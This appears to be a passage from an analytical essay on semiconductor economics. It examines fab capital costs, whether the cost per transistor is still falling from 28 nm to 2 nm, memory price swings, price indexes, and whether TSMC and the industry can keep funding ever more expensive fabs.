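Hutcheson's 2006 slides contain enough data to apply the formula to real fabs: the average cost of building and equipping a fab, its monthly output, its wafer size, and the number of transistors sold per square centimetre of silicon, which already allows for yield. The last three columns below assume five years of use.

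| Year | Fab cost | Wafers a month | Wafer diameter | Capital per wafer | Capital per cm² | Capital per million transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $4 million | 4,000 | 76 mm | $17 | $0.37 | $298 |
| 1980 | $25 million | 11,000 | 102 mm | $38 | $0.46 | $46 |
| 1985 | $100 million | 22,000 | 125 mm | $76 | $0.62 | $16 |
| 1991 | $650 million | 20,000 | 150 mm | $542 | $3.07 | $13 |
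| 1995 | $1.24 billion | 20,000 | 200 mm | $1,034 | $3.29 | $3.70 |
| 2003 (forecast) | $2.51 billion | 40,000 | 300 mm | $1,047 | $1.48 | $0.05 |

Between 1995 and 2003 the price of a fab doubled, but the capital cost per wafer barely changed, the cost per square centimetre fell by more than half, and the cost per transistor fell about 70-fold. The last column is only approximate because the density figures are industry-wide averages that include memory chips and the output of older fabs. Its fall since 1971 is consistent with Hutcheson's own statement that fab cost per transistor had dropped by four orders of magnitude since Moore's law began.

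The late 1980s look much less reassuring in the table. From 1985 to 1991 the price of a fab rose 6.5-fold, while the capital cost per transistor fell by only about 17 percent. The higher price of the fab offset almost all of the gain from denser chips and larger wafers. People in the early 1990s therefore had good reason to worry about fab costs, even by the measure that Ross and Hutcheson preferred.

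By 2010 Hutcheson was dismissing the idea of runaway fab costs. A speaker at a chip conference had predicted that fabs would soon cost $100 billion. In *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*, Hutcheson (2010) replied that on the existing trend the sun would burn out first, unless someone chose to build a fab that big. His example was a Toshiba flash memory fab that cost $8.5 billion and could process 240,000 wafers a month. Spread over five years of production, that is about $590 a wafer. He wrote that depreciation per wafer had been flat for 20 years, but his own figures support this only from about 1995, since the capital cost of a wafer nearly doubled between 1991 and 1995.

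Capital cost per wafer has almost certainly risen a lot since 2003. To match that year's $1,047 a wafer, a 2 nm fab that costs $25 billion would have to process about 400,000 wafers a month, ten times as many as the 2003 fab and far more than Toshiba's giant fab. Yields were already close to their ceiling in the 1990s, and chipmakers never moved to wafers larger than 300 mm, so the case for expensive fabs now rests mainly on transistor density.

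### Costs other than capital

A fab also pays for staff, materials, power and process development, so its capital cost per transistor can rise while its total cost per transistor falls. How much this matters depends on capital's share of wafer cost. Microprocessor Report (1993) put equipment depreciation at about a third of the cost of processing a wafer in a 0.8-micron fab. *Revised Model Reduces Cost Estimates* (1996) put depreciation at about 60 percent for a 0.35-micron process, this time including the clean room.

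The share was lower for TSMC. SemiWiki describes an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of TSMC's finances from 2004 to 2018. Depreciation was about 25 percent of revenue and other costs were 36 percent, so capital made up about 41 percent of all costs. SemiWiki's reviewer objects that the proportions differ between process generations, so the average may be wrong for a new fab.

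In the earlier example, a fab costs 40 percent more and gains only 20 percent in density, which raises the capital cost per transistor by 17 percent. The total cost per transistor changes far less. If other costs stay the same, it rises by about 3 percent when capital is 60 percent of the cost of a wafer, and falls by about 3 percent when capital is 41 percent.

In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004), the economist Kenneth Flamm calculates the cost of a component by multiplying the full cost of processing each unit area of silicon by the area of the chip, then dividing by the number of components on it. He cites one estimate that the processing cost per square centimetre rose by 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998. Because yields also improved, he treats the cost of good silicon as roughly constant. If a new generation halves the area of a component every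 three years, components then become 21 percent cheaper each year.

Even with no improvement in yields, the fall would have been about 16 percent a year. Actual prices fell faster, by about 30 percent a year for both memory chips and microprocessors between 1974 and 1995, after adjustment for quality. In a later paper, Flamm put the decline in the cost of making a transistor at 20 to 30 percent a year, "as long as it continued."

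### How cheaper transistors paid for bigger fabs

Lower costs per transistor have helped fund new fabs by increasing sales, according to Semiconductor Digest. Cheaper and better transistors open new markets, and chipmakers reinvest part of the extra revenue in the next process generation, which makes transistors cheaper again. Some of the new uses would once have seemed absurd, such as a dishwasher with more computing power than the whole world had in 1950.

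The feedback needs demand to be elastic: a 1 percent fall in price has to raise the number of transistors sold by more than 1 percent. Otherwise chipmakers sell more transistors for less money. If the elasticity is e, halving the price multiplies revenue by 2^(e−1). Hutcheson's figures for the price of an average transistor and the industry's revenue allow a rough estimate of e:

| | 1980 to 1995 | 1995 to 2005 |
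|---|---|---|
| Price per transistor | fell 53-fold | fell 60-fold |
| Transistors sold | rose 446-fold | rose 91-fold |
| Industry revenue | rose 8.5-fold | rose 1.5-fold |
| Implied elasticity | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Extra revenue per halving of price | 45 percent | 7 percent |

The estimate overstates the feedback, because it credits lower prices with growth that came from a larger world economy or from inventions such as the web. Even so, the feedback had become much weaker by the second period. Although 1995 was a boom year, comparing 1996 with 2006 gives the same elasticity of about 1.1. These figures end long before the surge in demand for AI chips, so they don't show how elastic demand is now.

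The feedback failed outright for memory chips. Between 1995 and 1998, the price of a bit of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, fell by 94 percent. Buyers bought 5.7 times as many bits, but sales fell from $40.8 billion to $14.0 billion. By 2005, a bit of DRAM sold for about 1/190 of its 1995 price, and sales were still only $32 billion.

Even when the feedback works, it may pay for fewer fabs each generation. Suppose every generation doubles density and raises the price of a fab by 40 percent, so that transistors become 30 percent cheaper, and chipmakers always spend the same share of revenue on fabs. If demand responds to falling prices as it did from 1980 to 1995, revenue grows by 21 percent per generation, and the industry can afford about 13 percent fewer fabs. It also needs about 13 percent fewer, because the number of transistors sold rises by only 73 percent while each fab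 makes twice as many. If demand responds as it did from 1995 to 2005, the number of fabs falls by about 26 percent per generation.

At those rates, an industry with ten leading-edge fabs would be down to one after about 16 generations in the first case and eight in the second. Each new fab would make cheaper transistors than the last, but the price of a fab would still matter eventually because an efficient fab has a minimum size. To keep the number of fabs constant, transistor sales would have to double each generation, which requires an elasticity of about 1.9.

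The chip industry's growing share of the economy helped pay for bigger fabs, but that share can't rise forever. Semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09 percent of US gross domestic product in 1965 to 0.77 percent in 1997, according to Flamm's figures.

Moore's law could also fail if the cost of a wafer rises faster than the number of working transistors on it. Transistors would then stop getting cheaper, and the new markets that depend on lower prices wouldn't appear. Design costs can have a similar effect for all but the largest customers. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a consultant's estimate from 2012 that a complex 14 nm chip would cost $200 million to $500 million to design. That adds $2 to $5 to each chip if the customer sells 100 million of them. If the customer sells only one million, it adds $200 to $500 to each, so cheaper transistors make little difference.

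### Why a worthwhile fab may go unfunded

The weakest part of Ross's argument is his bracketed proviso about raising the money. The capital cost per transistor measures what investors would get for their money if everything went to plan, but not how long they would wait for a return or how likely they are to lose their money.

The delay between paying for a fab and earning income from it adds a lot to the capital cost of each wafer. Microprocessor Report said that Intel had begun work on a fab in Arizona by 1993 and expected to spend $800 million before the first production chips in 1996. Suppose the owner of the $20 billion fab pays for it in three equal yearly instalments, the last a year before production starts, and then earns income at the end of each of the next five years. To give investors a return of 10 percent a year, each wafer has to contribute about $10,700 towards capital, compared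 with $6,667 under simple depreciation. If investors think the project is risky and demand 20 percent, the figure is about $16,200.

This can reverse Ross's comparison. If the $100 billion fab makes 12 times as many transistors as the $10 billion one, its capital cost per transistor is 17 percent lower under simple depreciation. But if investors want a return of 20 percent a year from the larger fab and only 10 percent from the smaller one, the larger fab's capital cost per transistor is about 27 percent higher. Investors might well want a higher return from the larger fab, since its owner has to find buyers for 12 times the output and a failure would cost them ten times as much.

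Chips also lose value quickly. If prices fall 30 percent a year, as they did in Flamm's data, a fab that keeps making the same chips at the same rate earns only 24 percent as much in its fifth year as in its first. The first year brings in 36 percent of the five-year total. An owner who opens a year late, while competitors bring out the next generation on time, loses roughly that share of the fab's lifetime revenue and still has to pay for all the equipment.

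*Slowing Moore's Law* describes companies that backed away from fabs, struggled to pay for them, or found partners to share the cost. Intel stopped work on Fab 42 in Arizona in 2014 after about $1 billion of construction, though it later finished the plant. Some observers blame the cost of a German fab for part of the financial trouble of AMD, once a strong competitor to Intel. Intel and Micron shared a flash memory fab that cost at least $3 billion, and New York State reportedly contributed $1 billion to a GlobalFoundries fab.

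Whether a fab's price is prohibitive depends on who is raising the money. In 2017 the chief executive of GlobalFoundries estimated that a 7 nm fab would cost $10 billion to $12 billion and a 5 nm fab $14 billion to $18 billion. A year later the company gave up on leading-edge production, and EEJournal (2018) cited an industry forecast that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel would offer it in high volume over the next five years. TSMC went ahead with Fab 18, a 5 nm plant whose $17 billion price was within the GlobalFoundries estimate.

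## Is the cost of a transistor still falling?

Ross's defence of expensive fabs works only if the number of working transistors on a wafer grows faster than the cost of making the wafer. In a 2005 chart reproduced in *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021), Intel projected that larger, 450 mm wafers would bring costs down again at the 22 nm generation. The industry never adopted those wafers, so reductions in the cost of a transistor had to come almost entirely from higher density. Around 2012, when the 22 nm generation went into production, chip designers began to complain that transistors had stopped getting cheaper.

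### The break at 28 nm

The best-known figures come from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm run by Handel Jones. They give the cost of a logic gate, a small circuit that performs one logical operation and typically uses about four transistors. In *Feature dimension reduction slowdown* (2012), Jones warned that a gate would probably cost more at 20 nm than at 28 nm, and that the same could be true at 14 nm. He repeated both warnings more firmly in *FinFETs Not the Best Silicon Road* (2014). In *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs* (2015), he expected costs to ease somewhat at 10 nm. But in a 2016 article, which witeken quotes in the forum thread *Handel Jones*, he described the cost of a gate as roughly flat from 28 nm to 7 nm. He explained that density was still growing faster than the cost of a wafer, but falling yields cancelled the gain.

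Some large customers behaved as if he was right about 20 nm. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation for their graphics chips and waited five years, until 2016, to move on from 28 nm. Flamm also quotes Samsung's director of foundry marketing, who said in 2015 that cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nm and would keep rising. Foundry prices are consistent with this. EEJournal reports 2018 figures from the research firm IC Insights showing that foundries earned slightly more than twice as much revenue per wafer at 20 nm or below as at 28 nm. A customer therefore needed about twice as many working transistors on each wafer to keep the cost per transistor from rising.

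Two later charts have spread the claim more widely. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2025) shows cost per transistor following Moore's law fairly well from 2004 to 2012 and then levelling off. The chart uses a normalised scale instead of dollars, and it comes from a 2019 talk by Steve Mollenkopf of the chip designer Qualcomm, so any points after 2019 were forecasts. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes a similar chart by Milind Shah of Google, in which the cost of 100 million gates has been flat or rising since 28 nm. Qualcomm and Google both buy their chips from foundries, so their charts probably show what foundries charge, including profit, rather than what foundries spend.

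Some sources also give a figure of $2.16 for 3 nm, usually without a unit. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* credits it to IBS and gives it as the cost of one transistor, which can't be right, since a chip with ten billion transistors would then cost $21.6 billion. The unit is most likely 100 million gates, because *Cost of transistors* plots a series with the same shape in that unit, taken from a 2020 investor presentation by the chip designer Marvell. If so, and if a gate has four transistors, $2.16 per 100 million gates equals $5.40 per billion transistors.

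### Intel's figures

Intel, however, told its investors that its transistors were still getting cheaper. In 2015 it published an index of its own costs from 130 nm, which it introduced at the start of the 2000s, to 14 nm in 2014. Over that period, the cost of processing a given area of wafer rose 2.5-fold, but the area of a transistor shrank to 4 percent of its original size, so each transistor cost about 11 percent as much. The latest step, from 22 nm to 14 nm, looked especially good, as the cost of a transistor fell by 38 percent even though the cost of wafer area rose by 29 percent.

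Flamm found that these numbers conflict with a slide Intel had shown investors three years earlier. In the 2012 version, the cost of a transistor fell by 89 percent between 90 nm and 22 nm, and the annual decline slowed. In the 2015 version, it fell by only 74 percent over the same generations, and the decline sped up at the end. Flamm attributes the difference to Intel's switch from counting the transistors on real chips to using a theoretical density, which ignores the extra space that wiring takes up.

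Delays also slow the fall in transistor costs. Intel expected transistors to be 41 percent cheaper at 10 nm, which it planned for 2017, but the chips came out in 2019. Even if the saving was as large as Intel forecast, spreading it over five years instead of three cuts the annual decline from 21 percent to under 10 percent.

Still, Intel's costs may really have fallen while its smaller rivals' costs didn't, because Intel made so many copies of each design. Every design needs its own set of masks, and these have become very expensive. Scotten Jones (2020), in *Economics in the 3D Era*, estimates the price of a set and compares the cost of a wafer when the customer makes 100 wafers with each set and when it makes 100,000:

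| Process generation | Mask set | Wafer cost at 100 wafers per set ÷ cost at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $43,000 | 1.4 |
| 90 nm | $165,000 | 2.0 |
| 28 nm | $1.2 million | 5.0 |
| 7 nm | $10.5 million | 18 |

The design cost per wafer also falls as a company makes more wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an IBS estimate for a fairly large 2 nm chip, which includes $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, or checking that the design works. Spread over 10,000 wafers, $725 million is $72,500 a wafer, more than twice the reported price of the wafer itself, but over a million wafers it is $725 a wafer. For a company that sells few chips, an older process can therefore be cheaper even if its transistors cost more to manufacture.

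The design cost estimates are unreliable. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?*, IBS estimated the cost of a 16/14 nm design at about $310 million in 2014 but $106 million in 2018. The same proportional cut would bring the 2 nm figure down to about $250 million. For 28 nm, IBS's later figure was $51 million, while Flamm cites a Gartner estimate of $170 million for 32/28 nm.

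### How much depends on yield

Scotten Jones's mask figures can also be used to estimate what a wafer cost without its masks. At 7 nm, a $10.5 million mask set spread over 100 wafers makes each wafer 18 times as expensive, which implies that the wafer alone cost about $6,000. The same calculation gives about $3,000 at 28 nm, so the cost of a wafer without masks roughly doubled between 28 nm and 7 nm.

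Density rose much more. AnandTech's *IBM Creates First 2nm Chip* lists 91.2 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 7 nm process and 16.5 million for Intel's 22 nm. TSMC's 28 nm process was probably no denser than Intel's 22 nm, so a 7 nm wafer could hold at least 5.5 times as many transistors for twice the cost. In theory, the cost of a transistor therefore fell by more than 60 percent over the period in which IBS reported it as flat.

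The catch is that this assumes every chip works and every design reaches the maximum density. For yield alone to cancel the gain, a process that produced 90 percent good chips at 28 nm would have to produce only about 33 percent at 7 nm. witeken, who posted the IBS chart, thought that a fall in yield as large as the rise in density "sounds quite a lot". It does seem too pessimistic for small chips on a mature process, though large chips on a new one can easily do that badly. If defects land at random, with D of them per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that work is:

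yield = e^(−A × D)

| Chip area | Young process (D = 0.3) | Mature process (D = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 74 percent | 90 percent |
| 8 cm² | 9 percent | 45 percent |

These defect rates are illustrative, but they show why published estimates can disagree so much. For the small chip, a working transistor costs 22 percent more on the young process than on the mature one, and for the large chip, five times as much. Anyone who compares a new generation in its first year with an old one in its fifth will tend to find that costs have risen. Processes keep getting cheaper for years after launch. TechInsights' *Most Wafer Production Costs Fell in 2024* reports declines at most of the fabs studied and forecasts more in 2025.

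The cost of a logic transistor probably stalled at 20 nm and 16/14 nm, then fell again by 7 nm for companies with high volumes and good yields. But it fell more slowly than before 2012, and many smaller customers may have seen no fall at all.

### From 5 nm to 2 nm

Recent generations appear to have done less to lower the cost of a transistor. In *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, Patel and Ahmad (2022) compared TSMC's 5 nm process with N3E, the version of 3 nm they expected most customers to use. An N3E wafer cost about 35 percent more. The densest logic became about 56 percent denser, which made each transistor roughly 13 percent cheaper. They called this the weakest improvement from a major new process in more than 50 years. A typical chip, which mixes logic, memory and analogue circuits, became only about 30 percent denser, so its transistors became slightly more expensive.

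TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so the figures for the next step come from press reports and analysts. SemiWiki carries media reports of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $30,000 or more for a 2 nm wafer. IBS also puts a 2 nm wafer at $30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. Patel and Ahmad rejected the $20,000 figure in 2022, but the comparison depends more on the ratio between the two prices than on their level.

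The table's density figures for 2 nm use Scotten Jones's 2020 projection of a 40 percent gain for dense logic at the equivalent step. For a mixed chip, they assume the same 30 percent gain as N3E. All the figures assume that every chip works.

| | 5 nm | 3 nm (N3E) | 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | $14,800 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Dense logic, transistors per mm² | 139 million | 216 million | 304 million |
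| Dense logic, price per billion transistors | $1.51 | $1.31 | $1.40 |
| Mixed chip, price per transistor (5 nm = 100) | 100 | 104 | 120 |

Dense logic gets a little cheaper at 3 nm and a little more expensive at 2 nm. The mixed chip gets more expensive at both nodes. The costs in the 2 nm column are probably too low. If density rises by only 15 percent, a transistor costs 30 percent more at 2 nm than at 3 nm.

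The next process, TSMC's 1.6 nm A16, moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* reports a rumour that wafer prices will rise by another 50 percent. Transistor density would also have to rise by 50 percent to keep the price per transistor the same.

*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) models the same generations for a large AI chip. It estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, though the latter is the middle of a wide range. These figures are much higher than those in the table, presumably because large chips have poor yields and real designs fall short of maximum density. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the exact amounts. In this model, transistors kept getting cheaper through N3E, but only barely, and stopped at 2 nm, which fits the table fairly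 well.

Hutcheson announced in October 2025 that Moore's law is dead. His view carries some weight because he had defended the law for more than 40 years, including against people who worried about the price of fabs. He thinks the law always depended on cheaper transistors creating new buyers, which stops when the cost of wafer area rises faster than transistor density. He expects a new version of the law to replace it, in which chipmakers use smaller features and new materials "to drive up value" instead of driving down cost. His evidence is demand from data centres. High-performance computing, which is largely AI, brought in 57 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

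Bajarin agrees that AI buyers can absorb the increase, because they care about the output of a whole data centre per dollar or per watt. Their suppliers can also absorb some of it. Bajarin puts gross margins on AI processors at about 75 percent, so manufacturing accounts for only about a quarter of the selling price. Even if manufacturing costs doubled and the supplier passed on the whole increase, the price would rise by about 25 percent. Makers of cheap chips don't have such margins, and Bajarin thinks that without AI, progress at the leading edge would have slowed drastically or paused.

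### Memory

Memory causes much of the trouble with mixed chips. Processors keep the data they need most urgently in SRAM, a fast memory beside the logic on the same chip. Each bit of SRAM takes six transistors. TSMC's densest SRAM cell occupied 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm. It shrank by 5 percent in the first version of 3 nm, but returned to 0.021 in the later N3E version because TSMC gave up the gain to improve yields. Since the wafer was 35 percent more expensive, each bit of on-chip memory then cost about 35 percent more.

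Memory that doesn't shrink also limits how much a chip shrinks when its logic gets denser. Patel and Ahmad describe a standard chip as 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analogue circuits by area. If only the logic shrinks, the chip can never get smaller than half its original size. If logic density rises by 56 percent in each generation, the density of the whole chip rises by 22 percent in the first generation and 16 percent in the second, because logic takes up less and less of the area. Designers can avoid some of this problem by putting memory on a separate, cheaper chip. SRAM may also have shrunk again at 2 nm, where the transistors have a different structure.

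Price declines have also slowed for the separate memory chips that computers use. Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by about 2 percent a year until 2016, according to Flamm. Prices for flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, kept falling, but by 13 percent a year instead of 27 percent. Flash makers partly overcame this by stacking cells in layers instead of shrinking them. Scotten Jones thought in 2020 that adding layers might stop lowering the cost per bit beyond about 400 layers, and he saw no clear way forward for DRAM. By 2025 the Stanford Emerging Technology Review found only modest improvement in the cost per bit of either type of memory.

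### Why price indexes disagree

Economists have used chip prices to track progress, but their estimates differ widely even for the same company's products. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimated that the quality-adjusted price of Intel's desktop processors fell by 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. The official US index fell by 6 percent a year, and Flamm's index fell by 3.5 percent a year between late 2010 and mid-2014. After four years, a given level of quality would cost 11 percent of its original price at the first rate and 87 percent at Flamm's.

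The official index probably followed the same models from month to month, which works well if old models get cheaper when better ones arrive. Intel cut the list price of every model introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about a fifth of those introduced after 2009. If Intel launches a faster processor at the same price as the old one and doesn't cut the old one's price, such an index records no change, although buyers get more for their money.

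Both research teams tried to solve this with hedonic indexes, which estimate statistically how price depends on a chip's qualities. They chose different qualities:

- Byrne and his colleagues used scores on standard performance tests, and only the prices from each chip's first year.
- Flamm used technical features such as clock speed, number of cores, memory and power consumption, and all the list prices.

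Flamm argues that features belong in the calculation because they affect both a chip's manufacturing cost and its speed. He cites work by Sawyer and So, who added features to the performance scores and got a much slower price decline. He also checked whether Intel's list prices had stopped reflecting real prices, and found that across 163 processors, shop prices followed list prices in the same way before and after 2006. But those data end in 2010, just before the years when the indexes differ most.

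A rougher comparison supports Byrne and colleagues, at least on how much performance buyers got for their money. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance rose by 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Together these imply that the price of a unit of performance fell by about 31 percent a year, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.5 percent figure.

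Neither index measures the cost of a transistor, though. A better design can get more performance from the same number of transistors, so quality-adjusted prices can fall even if manufacturing costs don't. Prices also depend on profit margins. Flamm notes that Intel began a determined effort to raise its margins around 2010, when AMD had become a much weaker competitor, so Intel's prices may have fallen more slowly than its costs.

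### How much of the increase comes from the factory

IBS's figures suggest that capital costs account for roughly 27 percent of the increase in a wafer's price from 3 nm to 2 nm. A fab that can process 50,000 wafers a month costs about $20 billion for 3 nm and $28 billion for 2 nm. These match the two fabs in the earlier example, so the capital cost per wafer rises from $6,667 to $9,333, which is $2,667 of the $10,000 price increase. Bajarin's capital estimates, which start at $16 billion for the same capacity at 5 nm, give a similar share of 26 to 31 percent for the whole increase from 5 nm to 2 nm.

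Under the payment schedule used earlier for the $20 billion fab, capital's share of the price increase rises to about 43 percent if investors earn a return of 10 percent a year, and to about 65 percent if they earn 20 percent. The factory therefore accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of the price increase, depending mostly on how risky investors think it is. Counting only capital costs, density would have to rise by 40 percent at 2 nm to keep the cost per transistor level, which is the full gain that Scotten Jones projected.

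The cost of extra processing steps overlaps with the cost of the fab, because most of them need extra machines. The first version of TSMC's 3 nm process used about 25 EUV layers, almost twice as many as 5 nm. A later version, N3E, cut that to 19, which made it cheaper. New types of transistor and wiring also make old tools less useful. Bajarin says that chipmakers could reuse 60 to 70 percent of their equipment at the last major transition, and that this share is now falling sharply.

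The remainder covers materials, energy, staff, process development and TSMC's profit, and no public figures separate them. Market power may play a part. According to media reports on SemiWiki, TSMC planned to raise prices for its most advanced existing processes by 5 to 10 percent from 2026, soon after TechInsights found production costs falling at most fabs. The media reports and the TechInsights finding cover different sets of processes, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Design costs explain none of the rise in wafer prices, because customers pay them separately.

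### What would settle it

A convincing test would follow one reference design, with a fixed mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits, through several process generations. For each generation, the foundry would report the cost of a working chip at the same age, say two years after volume production began, split into depreciation, other production costs and profit. It would report mask and design costs separately, for a stated number of wafers. If a working chip cost more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, excluding the foundry's profit, Hutcheson would be right about manufacturing cost. If it cost less, the higher prices would largely reflect bargaining power.

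Parts of this already exist. Patel and Ahmad's density figures for N3E use a single processor core, Arm's Cortex-A72, as a common basis for comparison. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* used industry estimates of Intel's operations to split its processor prices into components and separate changes in profit margins from changes in technology. But only the chipmakers have the actual costs, and less information is public than before. The US government stopped publishing its price index for microprocessors in 2015, apparently to protect confidential data, and Flamm found no new Intel figures on manufacturing costs after 2017.

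## Can the industry keep raising the money?

Even if transistors have stopped getting cheaper, chipmakers can keep building more expensive fabs as long as customers spend more on chips. In 1995, Moore doubted that they would. He expected the industry's sales never to go much above 1 percent of gross world product. Sales stayed below 1 percent for three decades but are on course to pass it in 2026.

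### Moore's ceiling

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which compiles the industry's sales figures, forecast in December 2026 that chip sales would reach $1.80 trillion that year and $2.60 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The table compares these forecasts, and the 2025 sales in WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), with world output at market exchange rates. The output figures come from the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026).

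| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $796 billion | $1,803 billion | $2,599 billion |
| World output | $118.2 trillion | $126.3 trillion | $131.9 trillion |
| Chip sales as a share of world output | 0.67 percent | 1.43 percent | 1.97 percent |
| The same, without memory chips | 0.48 percent | 0.62 percent | about 0.8 percent |

If the forecasts hold, Moore's ceiling was too low by a factor of about two. But his trend line was much too high. It reached 10 percent by about 2025, when the real figure was two-thirds of 1 percent.

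World output in current dollars grew by about 4.7 percent a year from 2018 to 2026, while the price of a fab has grown by about 8.5 percent a year since 1995. At those rates, nearly tripling the industry's share of world output offsets about 30 years of rising fab prices. Under Rock's law, it would offset less than nine years. The price of a single fab has barely outpaced the economy lately. TSMC's $17 billion Fab 18 cost 0.020 percent of world output in 2020, and a $28 billion fab for 2 nm chips costs 0.022 percent in 2026.

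But the industry has to keep its new share, and sales can't keep growing this fast. If chip sales and world output both kept growing at the rates forecast for 2027, chips would account for all of world output by about 2039, which is as absurd as the chart Moore showed in 1995.

In December 2025, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) forecast sales of $975 billion for 2026. WSTS raised that to $1.51 trillion in June 2026 and $1.80 trillion that December. The forecast nearly doubled in a year, and it could presumably fall about as quickly.

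### Why expensive memory doesn't make computing cheaper

Memory accounts for $793 billion, or 79 percent, of the $1,008 billion increase forecast for 2026. WSTS expects memory sales to rise 345 percent to $1,023 billion, while sales of logic chips rise 55 percent to $465 billion. If memory sales stayed at their 2025 level, the industry's sales would equal 0.80 percent of world output, still below Moore's ceiling.

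The extra memory revenue comes mostly from higher prices. In April, Gartner (2026) expected memory revenue to almost triple during the year, with prices up 125 percent for DRAM and 234 percent for flash. If DRAM made up two-thirds of memory sales in 2025 and the volume of both types grew at the same rate, memory makers would be selling only about 12 percent more bits for nearly three times the money. By August, Gartner (2026) had raised its forecast of memory revenue from $633 billion to $837 billion. Nobody can build and equip a fab in four months, so higher prices probably explain most of that revision too.

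Suppose a company sells 100 units of memory for $100, and they cost $60 to make. If the price triples and nothing else changes, its profit rises from $40 to $240, so it has six times as much to spend on fabs. The industry's share of world output also rises, but computing becomes more expensive, because a customer with $100 now gets 33 units instead of 100.

This almost reverses the cycle that paid for fabs in the past, when cheaper transistors attracted new buyers. High prices can still lead to cheaper memory once the new fabs open, but the revenue that paid for those fabs may then disappear, as much of it did after the DRAM boom of 1995. Gartner said in April that it expected no meaningful price relief until late 2027.

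Chip sales excluding memory are a better guide to how much revenue the industry can count on. They grow by 38 percent in 2026, to 0.62 percent of world output. That is a very good year by historical standards, but sales remain below Moore's ceiling.

### TSMC's spending

TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced logic chips, so its accounts are the best single test of whether fabs are becoming harder to afford. In October 2026 it kept its annual capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion and raised its revenue growth forecast to 44 percent, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported.

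The table gives eleven years of TSMC's capital intensity. The spending figures up to 2025 are from the data site TickerLeague. Revenue comes from the costs and gross margins in Stock Alarm's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited*, converted at each year's average exchange rate, so the percentages could be off by a point or two. The last row uses the midpoint of the company's budget range and its growth forecast.

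| Year | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $29 billion | $10.5 billion | 36 percent |
| 2017 | $32 billion | $11.2 billion | 35 percent |
| 2018 | $34 billion | $10.5 billion | 31 percent |
| 2019 | $35 billion | $15.5 billion | 45 percent |
| 2020 | $46 billion | $18.4 billion | 41 percent |
| 2021 | $57 billion | $30.6 billion | 54 percent |
| 2022 | $76 billion | $35.0 billion | 46 percent |
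| 2023 | $69 billion | $30.2 billion | 44 percent |
| 2024 | $90 billion | $29.6 billion | 33 percent |
| 2025 | $122 billion | $41.5 billion | 34 percent |
| 2026 (forecast) | $176 billion | $62 billion | 35 percent |

TSMC spends about the same share of its revenue on fabs and equipment as it did ten years ago, because its spending and revenue both rose about sixfold between 2016 and 2026. The share was high from 2019 to 2023, when TSMC was building ahead of demand, and then fell back. The analyst Kundojjala (2025) gives an even higher figure of 60 percent for 1997 to 2002, when the company was young and growing quickly.

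Higher prices are part of the reason. Stock Alarm shows TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, rising from 50 percent in 2016 to 60 percent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 66 percent. With its 2026 costs but its 2016 margin, TSMC would have revenue of about $120 billion and a capital intensity of about 52 percent. So customers are paying for the more expensive fabs through wafer prices that have risen faster than costs.

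TSMC's capital expenditure is also rising as a share of world output. It was 0.012 percent in 2018 and should reach 0.049 percent in 2026, a fourfold increase. Moore's arithmetic about this kind of growth still applies, although he set the ceiling too low.

For now, TSMC pays for its fabs out of its own earnings. Its 2024 annual report shows NT$1,826 billion of cash from operations and NT$865 billion of investment, mainly capital expenditure. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report with a transcript of the company's earnings call, puts cash from operations at about NT$920 billion and capital expenditure at NT$443 billion in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC ended that quarter with $126 billion in cash and securities, enough to build four 2 nm fabs.

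On the call, TSMC declined to give a budget for 2027 but said it would spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, when it spent about $101 billion. Goldman Sachs forecasts spending of $85 billion in 2027 and UBS forecasts $90 billion, while the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion. For spending of $75 billion to $90 billion to equal 35 percent of revenue, TSMC would need revenue of $214 billion to $257 billion, which would be growth of 22 to 46 percent in one year.

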